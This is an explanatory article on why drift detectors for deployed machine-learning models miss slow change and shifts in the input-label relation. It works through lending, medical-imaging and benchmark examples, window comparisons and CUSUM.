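# Why drift detectors miss slow change and changes in the input-label relation, and why retraining lags behind declining performance

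## What drift is and how a detector triggers retraining

A supervised machine-learning model uses known information about a case, the input X, to estimate an unknown outcome, the label Y. Its developers fit it to past cases for which they have both X and Y, then use it on new cases for which they have only X. This works as long as new cases resemble the old ones. When the cases change, the model usually becomes less accurate, and this change is called drift. A drift detector is a program that looks for drift in incoming data and raises an alarm when it finds it. In many systems, the alarm starts the training of a replacement model.

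Fritsch and Prescott (2026), in *Macroeconomic Parameter Instability in Auto Loan Loss Models*, used about 296,000 American loans to build a model that forecasts how many car loans will default over the next two years. Its inputs are facts about the borrower and the loan (credit score, age, balance, type of lender) and the recent change in unemployment in the borrower's state. When they checked how the pre-pandemic version would have done in 2020 and 2021, it overstated defaults by one percentage point, or 25 percent, which implies a forecast near 5 percent and an actual rate near 4. The error came mostly from the model's estimate of how unemployment affects defaults. The estimated increase in default risk from a one-point rise in unemployment was 16 percent in 2006 but 3 percent after 2020. Unemployment jumped in the pandemic, yet defaults fell. The usual explanation is government payments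 and lenders' payment holidays, although the estimate was still unstable when Fritsch and Prescott controlled for the payment holidays.

### Input drift and real drift

Each case that reaches a model at a given time is a draw from a joint distribution, P(X, Y), which assigns a probability to every combination of input and label. Drift is any change over time in that distribution. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning under Concept Drift*, sort drift by splitting the joint distribution into two factors:

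P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y|X)

P(X) describes how common each kind of input is, which for a lender means who applies. P(Y|X) is the probability of each label given the input, such as how often a given kind of applicant defaults. A change in P(X) is called input drift, and a change in P(Y|X) is called real drift. The two can occur separately, but Lu and colleagues note that they often occur together in practice.

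American credit scores in the pandemic are an example of both input drift and real drift. *The Effects of Credit Score Migration on Subprime Auto Loan and Credit Card Delinquencies* (Driscoll, Flagg and colleagues, 2024) reports that the share of people with subprime scores (below 620) fell from about 23 to 18 percent, as relief policies raised many scores. For a lender whose applicants followed the national pattern, that is input drift. The delinquency rate on subprime car loans also rose, from 12 percent at the end of 2019 to 15 percent in the third quarter of 2023. This is real drift, because the same input, "subprime", now went with a different chance of delinquency. Much of this drift came from borrowers moving between score groups. Many had moved up out of the subprime group, and those who remained were riskier on the whole. When Driscoll and colleagues sorted borrowers by their scores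 at the end of 2019, the subprime delinquency rate for the third quarter of 2023 was 10.4 percent rather than 15.2.

So whether a change counts as input drift or real drift depends partly on which inputs the model has. P(Y|X) would have changed much less for a model with access to each borrower's 2019 score than for one with only the current score. Lu and colleagues note that drift may come from hidden variables that nobody can measure directly. In lending, the wider economy is often such a variable. Upstart (2026), whose software is used to make consumer loans, publishes an index of how much macroeconomic conditions raise or lower defaults on those loans relative to a fixed baseline. On November 3, 2026, the index was 1.53, meaning that the economy was raising defaults by 53 percent over the long-run rate.

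Input drift can hurt a model even if P(Y|X) stays the same. Suppose a model errs on 5 percent of prime applicants and 20 percent of subprime ones. If the subprime share rises from 20 to 40 percent, the overall error rate rises from 8 to 11 percent, although the error rate within each group is unchanged. If the subprime share falls, the overall error rate falls too. Real drift is more serious because the rule the model learned is out of date.

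Real drift can also occur without any change in the distribution of the inputs, P(X). People sometimes call this "non-distributional" change, which is confusing because the joint distribution does change when P(Y|X) changes. Lu and colleagues give an example in which points are spread evenly over a square with sides of length 10, and a point belongs to one class if its coordinates add up to less than 8 and to the other class otherwise. Later the dividing line moves to 9, while the points remain evenly spread. The strip between the two lines covers 8.5 percent of the square, so a model that had the old line exactly right goes from no errors to errors on 8.5 percent of cases.

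Drift terminology varies between papers. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) uses "concept drift" only for a change in P(Y|X), while *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) uses it for any change in the joint distribution. Input drift is also called "virtual drift", "data drift" or, when P(Y|X) stays fixed, "covariate shift". *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) lists seven names for real drift, including "population drift". *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) instead uses "population drift" for a change in the population from which the cases come.

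### How drift unfolds over time

Either factor can change quickly or slowly. Cerqueira and colleagues define the width of a drift as w = d_e − d_s, where d_s is the point at which the drift starts and d_e the point at which it ends. Abrupt drift has a width of zero because one distribution replaces another at a single moment. This can happen, for example, when a chemical plant swaps a sensor for one with a different calibration, or when a new regulation changes lending overnight.

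Gradual drift has a width above zero and can take two forms. In the first, old and new cases arrive side by side in shifting proportions, as when a bank moves its branches to a new application form one at a time. Cerqueira and colleagues simulate this by raising the probability that a case comes from the new distribution linearly from 0 at d_s to 1 at d_e, so a quarter of the way through, a case has a one in four chance of being new. In the second form, incremental drift, the distribution moves through intermediate stages, as when a sensor slowly wears out or borrowers' habits change over several years. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) strictly separates the two forms, but other work does not. Dasari, for example, uses "gradual" for a continuous change from one labelling rule to another, which would be incremental under the stricter usage.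 Here "gradual drift" covers both forms unless the difference matters.

Recurring drift brings back a distribution seen before. The standard example in lending is seasonal borrowing, which *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) and other sources use. A recurring change can arrive abruptly or gradually. Gama and colleagues write that real data often contain a mixture of drift types, while most methods assume only one, usually a sudden change that never reverses.

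### A detector in four steps

Detectors differ a good deal in their mathematics but have the same basic structure. Lu and colleagues describe it in four stages, as do Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023) in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*. The stages are easiest to follow through an example, such as a lender who wants to know whether the mix of applicants has changed.

1. Choose two stretches of data. The reference window stands for normal conditions, and the recent window holds the latest cases. The reference can stay fixed on the training data, grow as cases arrive, or slide forward through the stream. Length matters too, because a long window can blend together distributions that shorter windows would show to be distinct.
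2. Summarise each window. The lender might record the share of subprime applicants. Other detectors build a histogram of every input, or fit a small model to each window.
3. Compute a difference between the summaries. For a single share this is a subtraction. For whole histograms a common choice is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the gaps between matching bars (each bar being a share of the total).
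4. Compare the difference with a threshold, and raise an alarm if it is larger. Two samples from the same distribution almost never match exactly, so the threshold has to allow for chance. A statistical test usually sets it.

The last step involves the main compromise. Suppose 23 percent of applicants in a long training record were subprime, the true share has now dropped abruptly to 18 percent, and 100 applications arrive each week. If nothing had changed, the share in a recent window of n applications would vary around 23 percent with a standard error of √(0.23 × 0.77 / n). A threshold of two standard errors gives a false alarm in roughly one check out of 22 when there is no drift. A threshold of three standard errors reduces that to about one in 370.

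The stricter threshold reduces false alarms but more than doubles the detection delay, which is the time between the start of a change and the alarm. A drop of five points equals two standard errors once the recent window holds about 283 applications from after the change, which takes a little under three weeks. It equals three standard errors at about 638 applications, which takes more than six weeks. Even at these counts, the odds of an alarm are only about even, because the observed share may fall on either side of 18 percent. The size of the change affects the delay even more. The number of applications required grows with the inverse square of the drop, so a one-point drop would take 25 times as many as a five-point drop, or about 71 weeks' worth at the looser threshold.

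Tuning cannot remove this compromise. Hinder and colleagues note that 100 cases may be enough to reveal drift in one stream while 10,000 are too few in another, and that a small enough change will go undetected in any finite sample. They therefore put control of false alarms first and accept that mild drift may be missed, reasoning that it usually does less damage. Whether this is the right priority depends on the application. *Concept Drift Monitoring and Diagnostics of Supervised Learning Models via Score Vectors* (2020) tested detection on models that scored credit-card applicants for a large financial company. The training data ran from 2003 to 2005, and the aim was to raise an alarm as early as possible before the crash that began in December 2007. A lender in that position would probably accept several false alarms to get a few extra months of warning.

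The compromise also affects how researchers score detectors. Cerqueira and colleagues count an alarm as correct if it comes between the start of the drift and a set deadline after its end. They count any other alarm as false, and a drift with no alarm in that period as missed. They average the delay over detected drifts only. A detector that catches the easy cases and misses the rest can therefore have a short average delay, so they insist on reading the delay alongside the share of drifts caught.

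A data-based detector compares recent inputs with reference inputs and needs no labels, so it can run as soon as a case arrives. An error-based detector applies much the same procedure to the model's error rate. This requires the true label of each case, which in credit scoring may come a year after the prediction. An error-based alarm is evidence that the model has got worse, whichever factor of the joint distribution changed, while a data-based alarm is evidence only that the inputs have changed, and someone has to assume that this matters for accuracy. In 2020 a data-based detector on the car-loan model would very likely have fired, because unemployment was one of the inputs and had risen sharply. It would have been natural but wrong to conclude from that alarm that more defaults were coming.

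### Triggered and periodic retraining

In triggered retraining, a drift alarm prompts a person or program to gather recent labelled cases, train a new model on them and replace the old one, which keeps making predictions in the meantime. Some detectors prepare for this with two thresholds. Crossing the lower one produces a warning, and the system starts saving cases. If the higher one is then crossed, the drift is confirmed and the saved cases become the new training set. A simpler trigger uses no statistical test and starts retraining whenever the average error over recent cases exceeds a fixed limit.

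In periodic retraining, the owner retrains the model at a fixed interval, regardless of alarms or changes in the data. Dasari calls this the de facto industrial standard and derives the interval from a retraining budget, so 20 retrainings over a stream of 10,000 cases means one every 500 cases. Gama and colleagues call such strategies "blind" and triggered ones "informed". They criticize blind strategies for discarding old data at a constant rate, which is too slow when the world is changing and too fast when it is not.

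Deciding when to retrain is hard because retraining and mistakes both cost money. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) treats the decision as minimising the two costs together over a period, which requires a forecast of how the current model will perform if left in place. On a stable stream, nearly every scheduled retraining is unnecessary. But a schedule cannot raise a false alarm, and the longest wait before the next retraining begins is known in advance. With a monthly schedule, the wait is at most a month and averages about two weeks if drift is equally likely to start on any day. Triggered retraining can be much quicker and cheaper when the detector works, but the wait has no limit, because the old model stays in service if the detector misses the drift.

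## Why monitoring inputs cannot reveal a change in the input-label relation

A data-based detector may miss a drift because the change is small or too few recent cases have arrived, and collecting more inputs will eventually solve either problem. But if P(Y|X) changes while P(X) stays the same, a detector without labels raises alarms exactly as often as it would if nothing had changed, however much data it has.

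### The argument

Let T be the number that a data-based detector compares with its threshold. For example, T could be the difference between two proportions, or the accuracy of a small classifier trained to distinguish old inputs from new ones.

1. The distribution of T depends only on how the detector computes it and on the distribution of the inputs that go in.
2. If P(X) is the same before and after the change, the inputs in the recent window have the distribution they would have had anyway. T therefore has the same distribution too.
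3. The probability that T exceeds the threshold is therefore also the same. It equals the false-alarm rate that the owner accepted when setting the threshold.

*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) states the argument in this general form. *A benchmark and survey of fully unsupervised concept drift detectors* (Lukats, Zielinski and colleagues, 2024) draws the same conclusion about the detectors it tested. If successive cases depend on one another, as in a time series, P(X) in step 2 must mean the joint distribution of the whole sequence of inputs, because a change in their order could also affect T.

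After a change in P(Y|X) alone, the lender's detector with a threshold of two standard errors still raises an alarm in about one of every 22 checks. If the lender checks once a week on fresh applications, the first alarm comes after 22 weeks on average, and its timing is unrelated to the change. Someone reviewing the records later could easily mistake the alarm for a slow but successful detection.

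Hinder and colleagues describe real drift as Y depending on when a case arrives, even among cases with the same X. A list of dated inputs contains no information about Y, so it cannot show this dependence.

### A worked example

Suppose inputs come in two equally common kinds, A and B. At first, 90 percent of A cases and 10 percent of B cases have the label 1. A well-fitted model predicts 1 for every A and 0 for every B, with 90 percent confidence. Then the relation changes, and 60 percent of A cases and 40 percent of B cases have the label 1.

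| Quantity | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share of inputs that are A | 50% | 50% |
| Share of predictions that are 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Model's confidence in each prediction | 90% | 90% |
| Share of all labels that are 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Share of A cases with label 1 | 90% | 60% |
| Share of B cases with label 1 | 10% | 40% |
| Accuracy | 90% | 60% |

The overall share of 1s stays at 0.5 because the fall among A cases cancels the rise among B cases (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 before the change and 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 after it). Even an owner who knew the total number of 1s each month, as a lender knows its total defaults, would not see the change from that total. The owner could detect it with a few labels matched to their own inputs. In 20 such cases, the model would make about two errors before the change and about eight after it.

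The model's accuracy could even fall to zero without changing the first four rows. This would happen if every A case had the label 0 and every B case had the label 1.

Retraining would not restore the lost accuracy in this example. A still has the label 1 more often than not, so a new model would make the same predictions and be right 60 percent of the time. But it would report 60 percent confidence instead of 90, which matters a good deal to a lender who sets interest rates by estimated risk. If the shares had moved further, to 30 percent for A and 70 percent for B, the old model would be right 30 percent of the time and a retrained one 70 percent. The inputs are the same in both cases, so monitoring them cannot show whether retraining is worthwhile.

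### Monitoring the model's outputs

Many monitoring systems also track the model's predictions and its confidence in them. A fixed model computes both from X, so they are also examples of T and cannot reveal a change in the input-label relation. The same limit applies to methods that estimate accuracy from the model's confidences.

Solozobov tested this on 1.37 million loans made through the American lending platform Lending Club between 2008 and 2018. The model was a logistic regression fitted to the 2008 loans. Four monitors compared each later year with 2008 on the borrowers' data, the model's risk scores, its confidence, and the entropy of its predictions (a measure of how close they are to an even split). Solozobov then flipped the recorded outcomes of some loans between repaid and defaulted, starting with 3 percent of loans in 2009 and reaching 25 percent from 2013 on. The flips changed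 none of the four readings in any year, although flipping a random 25 percent of outcomes would reduce a model's accuracy from 80 percent to 65 percent.

The monitors' readings could not have changed when Solozobov flipped a quarter of the outcomes, because the calculation did not use outcomes, so the experiment is more a test of the software than evidence about credit. The results without flipping are more informative. Borrowers changed so much after 2008 that all four monitors had crossed their thresholds by 2012 and stayed above them through 2018. The combined alarm was therefore at its maximum in each of those years, with or without the flipped outcomes.

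Solozobov also suggests running several models side by side and treating growing disagreement between them as a sign of real drift. This fails if the models are fixed, because whether they disagree about a case then depends only on the input X. It can work if one of the models keeps learning from new labels, but then the system needs labels.

### When unlabelled data can reveal real drift

Real drift often comes with input drift, which a data-based detector can find. *Change with Delayed Labeling* (Žliobaitė, 2010) analysed when this happens, and *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (2021) adapts that analysis into four cases. If both P(X) and P(Y|X) change, the drift is important and observable. If only P(X) changes, the drift is observable, but the rule for assigning labels still holds. If only P(Y|X) changes, the drift is important but unobservable.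 If neither changes, there is no drift.

According to Krempl and Spiliopoulou (2013) in *Advanced Issues in Stream Classification*, detecting a change in P(Y|X) from the inputs requires a relation between that change and the change in P(X). The relation must be dependable, so it is not enough for the two changes to coincide once. Otherwise, an alarm shows that the inputs have changed but not whether the model still works.

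*Expert-Driven Monitoring of Operational ML Models* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a web shop that uses customers' age and recent page visits to predict who will leave. If the shop runs a marketing campaign aimed at young people, the average age of its customers falls, but the relation the model learned still holds. If a competitor runs such a campaign, the shop's young customers visit fewer pages and start to leave, and the learned relation no longer holds. Both campaigns shift the inputs, so a detector that only tests for a shift cannot distinguish between them.

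Monitoring inputs can reveal a change in the input-label relation if we assume that something else has stayed the same. The best-known assumption of this kind is label shift, in which the label frequencies P(Y) change but the distribution of inputs for each label, P(X|Y), does not. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) develops a detector for this situation that needs no labels.

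Suppose 80 percent of patients with flu have a fever, as do 10 percent of patients without flu. When 10 percent of patients have flu, the share with a fever is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 17 percent. When 30 percent have flu, it is 31 percent. This rise is visible in the inputs, and a clinic could use it to calculate the new share of patients with flu. The change is also real drift, because the probability that a feverish patient has flu has risen from 47 to 77 percent.

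But the calculation depends on the assumption. Suppose instead that flu stays at 10 percent and some other infection raises the share of fevers among patients without flu from 10 to about 26 percent. The overall share with a fever is again 31 percent, but the probability that a feverish patient has flu falls from 47 to 26 percent. The same change in the inputs is therefore consistent with two opposite changes in P(Y|X), and telling them apart requires labels or knowledge from outside the data.

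Other methods get that outside knowledge in different ways. Krempl and Spiliopoulou describe "drift mining", which uses old labelled data to learn how P(X) and P(Y|X) have changed together. If the pattern holds, an owner can update the model from new inputs before any of their labels arrive. Leest and colleagues propose asking a company's staff to list events that could break the model and estimate how each would shift the inputs. When the inputs shift, software compares the shift with the list and reports the most likely cause. Neither method helps much with an event unlike any in the records or on the list.

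An owner can also monitor variables that the model does not use. If a rise in unemployment caused the change in the A/B example, tracking unemployment would reveal the rise even though the shares of A and B had not moved. The owner would still have to judge what the rise meant for the model, which was difficult in the pandemic, when unemployment jumped but car-loan defaults fell.

### How detectors do when the inputs move

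Lukats and colleagues tested how well label-free detectors work. They found 61 publications on the subject, ten of which presented an algorithm that met their criteria, such as a description complete enough to implement. They ran seven of the ten on eleven real data streams, leaving out two that were too slow and one whose results depended mostly on chance.

Lukats and colleagues could count detected and missed drifts in only one of the eleven streams, because only that one has drifts at known moments with stable periods in between. It consists of 52,848 recordings of insects' wing beats inside a trap. Wing-beat frequency varies with temperature, and the stream's creators ordered the recordings by temperature to produce five abrupt drifts. The combined score in the table, where higher is better, is the average number of cases between false alarms, divided by the average detection delay and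 multiplied by the share of drifts caught.

| Detector | Combined score | Cases between false alarms | Delay in cases | Drifts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D3 | 104.6 | 20,664 | 92 | 60% |
| BNDM | 33.7 | 4,927 | 146 | 0% |
| SPLL | 31.2 | 5,185 | 133 | 20% |
| CSDDM | 10.6 | 2,328 | 220 | 0% |
| OCDD | 7.9 | 3,348 | 340 | 20% |
| IBDD | 7.0 | 2,451 | 211 | 40% |
| UDetect | 4.7 | 1,446 | 248 | 20% |

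D3, which trains a classifier to separate reference inputs from recent ones, has by far the best score even though it missed three of the five drifts. It scores well because it rarely gives a false alarm and responds quickly to the drifts it detects. It is poorly suited to triggering retraining, however, because the old model stays in service after every missed drift. BNDM, which tests each input variable separately, detected all five drifts but gave one false alarm per 4,927 cases, or roughly ten over the whole stream and two for every real drift.

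These figures are also optimistic. Each row shows the best of many settings, which Lukats and colleagues could pick only because they knew where the drifts were. An owner choosing settings in advance would probably do worse. The test is also easy because temperature changes the wing beats themselves and the drifts are abrupt.

On the other ten streams, the benchmark could only measure the detectors indirectly, by the accuracy of a classifier that starts afresh after each alarm. This is a weak measure. On most of the insect streams and on a weather stream, nearly all the detectors came within about a percentage point of the best. On a stream of photographed outdoor objects, the classifier reached 81 percent accuracy with the best detector, but repeating the previous object's label gives about 90 percent because the stream is mostly in order. The benchmark therefore provides direct evidence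 about detection on only one real stream, and the ranking there depends on how much a missed drift matters.

Artificial data could have supplied more, but Lukats and colleagues found few suitable streams in River and MOA, two widely used software packages. Many of the streams in these packages change only the labelling rule, like the square with the moving dividing line described earlier, and no detector in the study could respond to that. They therefore built two streams in which the inputs also change, each with about 30 abrupt drifts. At their best-scoring settings, five of the seven detectors detected every drift on one stream, and six did on the other.

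### Retraining when the inputs become unfamiliar

A detector that misses some drifts could still be good enough for deciding when to retrain. *Entropy-Triggered Retraining as Nonequilibrium Entropy Production in Deployed Machine Learning Systems* (Shikhman, 2026) tested a trigger based on relative entropy, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. If p(x) is the density of recent inputs and q(x) the density at the last retraining, relative entropy is the average of log(p(x)/q(x)) over recent inputs. It is zero when the two distributions are the same. The system keeps a running average of relative entropy and retrains when the latest value is more than two standard deviations above that average.

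Shikhman used a logistic regression on four streams to compare the trigger with retraining at every time step. The error measure is log loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the outcome that occurred. Lower is better, and a model that always predicts 50 percent gets 0.693.

| Stream | Log loss, retraining every step | Log loss, entropy trigger | Retrainings, relative to every step |
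|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data | 0.559 | 0.561 | 15.0% |
| US share prices | 0.698 | 0.702 | 2.0% |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.646 | 0.638 | 2.7% |
| Heartbeats (ECG) | 0.129 | 0.322 | 1.5% |

On three of the streams, the trigger nearly matched or slightly beat constant retraining with a small fraction of the work. This evidence for the trigger is limited in three ways. On share prices, where the task was to predict whether the market would rise the next day, both methods did worse than a constant guess of 50 percent. Neither model had learned anything useful, so there was no accuracy for drift to reduce. In the synthetic data, Shikhman made the inputs move and the correct decision rule rotate at the same time, which is the favourable case in Žliobaitė's analysis. The comparison also lacks a fixed schedule with the same number of retrainings, so it does not show whether the trigger's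 timing was better than a regular schedule's.

On the heartbeat data, where the task was to tell normal beats from abnormal ones, log loss was two and a half times as high with the trigger. The typical (geometric mean) probability given to the correct answer fell from 88 to 72 percent. Shikhman's explanation is that the important changes were in how normal and abnormal beats look, and that these hardly showed in the overall distribution of inputs because heartbeats already vary so much between patients and recordings. The result fits the invisibility argument but does not establish it, because the trigger fired at only 1.5 percent of steps and Shikhman notes that a more sensitive threshold might be needed. If so, some of the increase in log loss came from the threshold setting rather than from a limit on what inputs can reveal.

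### Input drift that does no harm

A data-based detector can also make the opposite error and raise an alarm about a change that does not matter. If P(Y|X) is fixed and a model errs equally often on every kind of input, changing the mix of inputs cannot alter its error rate, but the detector will still respond to the new mix.

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, found a case of this in 239,235 chest X-rays from a hospital system in Mississauga, Ontario. The X-rays date from 2016 to 2020, and a classifier estimated whether each one showed any of 14 conditions. A detector compared the images and the classifier's outputs from different periods. It raised an alarm, with some delay, after COVID-19 arrived in March 2020, and it also picked up the end of the first wave. The classifier's AUROC barely moved.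 (AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient with a condition above a randomly chosen patient without it.)

"No harm" here refers only to the classifier's average score over 14 conditions. In related tests, Kore and colleagues found that scores for single conditions moved more than the averages did. The "true" labels came from software that read the radiologists' reports, and drift can affect these labels too. COVID-19 was not one of the 14 conditions, so failing to identify it could not lower the score.

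The detector's sensitivity also had little to do with medical importance. With 4,000 images in each sample, it responded when Kore and colleagues enriched the recent sample by 5 percent with patients aged 18 to 35, but for patients over 65 it responded only at 30 percent. The researchers could not explain the difference. With 500 images per sample, it missed every increase in male patients they tried, up to 50 percent.

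Very large samples cause the reverse problem. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a common choice for drift detection, measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. With 500 cases in each window, the gap must reach about 8.6 percentage points to be significant at the 5 percent level. With a million in each, 0.2 points is enough, and a difference that small will rarely affect a model. *A monitoring framework for deployed machine learning models with supply chain examples* (2022) describes applying variants of this test to sales-forecasting models, in the hope that data shifts would give early warning of worse forecasts. According to Solozobov, every result was highly significant but not operationally meaningful.

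Even a large change in the data can be harmless if it doesn't affect the model's outputs. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful* with two public chest X-ray classifiers. Each classifier turns an image into 1,024 numbers and computes its 18 outputs as weighted sums of those numbers. Because there are far more numbers than outputs, the numbers can change in many ways without changing any output. Badea and colleagues made six such changes. A detector that monitored the internal numbers flagged all six, while one that monitored five of the outputs flagged none.

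They then degraded the images in 30 ways, for example with blur, noise or changes in brightness. The detector on the internal numbers raised an alarm in 97 percent of cases and the one on the outputs in 52 percent. In the typical case, about 87 percent of the change in the internal numbers (measured by its squared size) had no effect on the five outputs. The size of the shift in the output probabilities predicted fairly well how much worse those probabilities had become. The shift in the internal numbers predicted this no better than assuming average damage every time, although it was the best predictor of the fall in AUROC. Both classifiers were mediocre on these images, with AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.71, but the result for harmless alterations also held for two better classifiers.

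Monitoring outputs therefore avoids some pointless alarms, though it is no better at catching real drift that leaves P(X) alone.

Kore and colleagues conclude that hospitals should still monitor inputs, but treat an alarm as a reason to check the model. When labels are slow or expensive, hospitals can use alarms to decide when to pay doctors to label a fresh sample, so that accuracy can be measured directly. Retraining immediately is riskier. If P(Y|X) has not changed, the old cases are still valid, and discarding them leaves the new model with less training data. In the tests by Lukats and colleagues, accuracy on most streams rose with the number of restarts up to a point and then often fell, probably because the classifier had too little data after each restart.

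## Why slow change is hard to tell from noise

A model's owner who has true labels can track its error rate, which reveals any change in the input-label relation that makes the model worse. But the measured error rate also varies by chance, and over a short period a slow rise is much smaller than this variation. Telling the two apart takes a very large number of cases.

Suppose a model's true error rate climbs steadily from 10 to 15 percent over 100,000 cases. The slope, c, is 0.05 / 100,000, or 5 × 10⁻⁷ per case. If each wrong prediction counts as 1 and each right one as 0, the standard deviation of the results, σ, at a 10 percent error rate is √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.3. This example assumes for now that labels arrive immediately and that one error does not make the next more likely.

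### Comparing neighbouring windows

Suppose a detector compares the error rate in the latest n cases with the error rate in the n cases before them.

1. The middles of the two windows are n cases apart. Once both windows lie inside the drift, their true error rates differ by cn.
2. An average over n cases has a standard error of σ/√n, so the difference between two such averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n).
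3. If the detector raises an alarm at z standard errors, the expected difference reaches the threshold when cn = zσ√(2/n).
4. Solving for n gives the shortest window that will do: n = (√2 · zσ / c)^(2/3).

The table applies this to the example.

| Cases per window | True difference (points) | Standard error (points) | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 1.34 | 0.04 |
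| 5,000 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 1.2 |
| 18,600 | 0.93 | 0.31 | 3.0 |
| 30,000 | 1.50 | 0.24 | 6.1 |

With windows of 1,000 cases and a threshold of three standard errors, the measured difference has to exceed 4 points to raise an alarm, and the drift contributes only 0.05 points. Such a detector raises alarms about as often as it would if the model were stable. To detect the drift, it needs windows of about 18,600 cases, and the drift has to continue for about 37,000 cases to fill both. Even then, each check has only about a 50% chance of raising an alarm.

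A sudden jump is far easier to detect. If the error rate goes from 10 to 15 percent at once, windows before and after the jump differ by 5 points whatever their length, and windows of about 650 cases are enough. Detecting the slow drift takes windows 29 times as long, even though it ends at the same error rate.

*Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) reports that large windows may miss rapid drift, while small ones may not capture gradual change. With windows of 18,600 cases, a sudden five-point jump takes about 3,500 cases to produce a difference of 0.93 points, because most cases in the recent window still predate the jump. A five-point rise that ended sooner would probably go unnoticed. Some detectors, such as ADWIN, therefore try many window lengths.

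Comparing neighbouring windows may not detect a weaker drift at all. If the error rate rose by one percentage point over the same 100,000 cases, each window would need about 54,500 cases, so two windows would not fit inside the drift.

### Fixed and rolling reference windows

The detector in this example has a rolling reference window, which moves forward with the recent one, so slow drift enters both windows. By the time the error rate reaches 14 percent, the reference window is also at about 14 percent, and the true difference between the two 1,000-case windows is still 0.05 points. Because this difference never grows, waiting does not make the drift easier to detect.

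A fixed reference window contains only data from before the drift, so the difference between it and the current window keeps growing. With 1,000 cases in each window, the difference reaches the four-point threshold about 81,000 cases after the drift began. If the reference window is so long that its noise hardly matters, the threshold falls to 2.8 points, and the difference reaches it after about 57,000 cases.

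A short recent window is noisy, but a long one lags because it includes older, better results. With a window of n cases, the expected difference reaches the threshold when c(t − n/2) = zσ/√n, where t is the number of cases since the drift began. A window of about 14,800 cases gives the shortest wait, about 22,200 cases.

Any chance error in a fixed reference affects every later comparison. The error rate in a 1,000-case reference is typically off by about one percentage point. A fixed reference also goes out of date. Solozobov's loan monitors kept 2008 as their reference and could not signal anything new once they were all above their thresholds.

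Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, used both arrangements. They applied a rolling reference to artificial streams whose labelling rule changed at set points. With windows of 5,000 cases, their best test detected every change in three families of streams. In a table of 137.5 million rows from Trendyol, a Turkish online retailer, they compared a fixed reference of 100,000 rows with 50 successive blocks of about 2.75 million rows. The table had no true outcomes, so they constructed a label and altered it in some rows. When they altered between 5 and 10 percent of labels, their best test flagged 80 percent of the drifted blocks and 3 percent of the others. When they altered less than 0.6 percent, no test could reliably distinguish drifted blocks from the others.

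Sampling noise alone does not seem to explain that failure. In the weak scenario with a sudden change, the share of 1s among the labels should have moved by about 0.6 percentage points if the altered rows were typical, and the standard error with 100,000 reference rows is about 0.13 percentage points. But the tests compared eleven columns at once, and the blocks also differed for ordinary business reasons. One block from before the drift scored about 20 times the pre-drift average, and it largely determined the alarm threshold for the best test. Pullu and colleagues leave open whether a better threshold would have helped. More rows reduce the sampling error, σ/√n, but not the real fluctuations from one week to the next, and a slow drift has to stand out from both.

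### Adding up small differences with CUSUM

A detector can avoid choosing a window length by keeping a running total of small excesses. The best-known such method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. CUSUM works as follows for a model that normally errs on 10 percent of cases.

1. Start the total, W, at zero.
2. After each case, add 1 if the prediction was wrong and 0 if it was right. Then subtract the normal error rate, 0.10, and a small allowance, k.
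3. If the total is below zero, set it back to zero.
4. Raise an alarm when the total reaches a threshold, h.

In one line, with x equal to 1 for an error and 0 otherwise:

W_new = max(0, W_old + x − 0.10 − k)

The reset in step 3 stops a long good period from building up credit that would hide a later decline. The allowance pulls the total back towards zero while the model is stable. Its usual value is half the shift the owner wants to catch, which is also the default in the statistics program JMP.

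For a five-point shift, k is 0.025. Each error then adds 0.875 to the total and each correct prediction subtracts 0.125, so seven correct predictions cancel one error. The total keeps returning to zero at an error rate of 10 percent, where there are nine correct predictions for every error, but climbs at 15 percent, where there are fewer than six.

At an error rate of 12.5 percent, the average step in the running total is zero. If the error rate rises to 12 percent and stays there, the excess never accumulates on average, although chance alarms become more frequent. In the slow drift, the average step turns positive only after 50,000 cases. An alarm will often come sooner, because the average downward step shrinks as the error rate approaches 12.5 percent, and a run of errors can then carry the total over the threshold.

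A smaller allowance makes CUSUM more sensitive to small shifts but slower to detect large ones. If the owner designs for a one-point shift, the allowance k is 0.005 and the average step turns positive after 10,000 cases of the drift. But the threshold must be five times as high to give the same guarantee against false alarms, so a sudden five-point jump takes about 1,840 cases to detect instead of 660.

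The allowance is half the target shift because of how CUSUM is defined. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) defines it through the log-likelihood ratio, which is the logarithm of the ratio of an observation's probability after the change to its probability before. If the noise is Gaussian with variance σ² and the mean moves from μ to μ + d, the log-likelihood ratio for an observation x is (d/σ²)(x − μ − d/2). Apart from the constant factor d/σ², this is the observation minus the normal mean minus half the shift. On average, it is negative before the change and positive after.

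In their illustration, the mean of a noisy series moves from 0 to 0.1 after 500 observations, while the standard deviation stays at 1. The change is invisible in a plot of the data. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM detects it after 60 observations. That run was lucky, since the average delay at that setting is in the hundreds. With a threshold of 1, CUSUM would have given a false alarm at observation 112. The five-point jump in the example is similarly small for a single case, at one sixth of a standard deviation.

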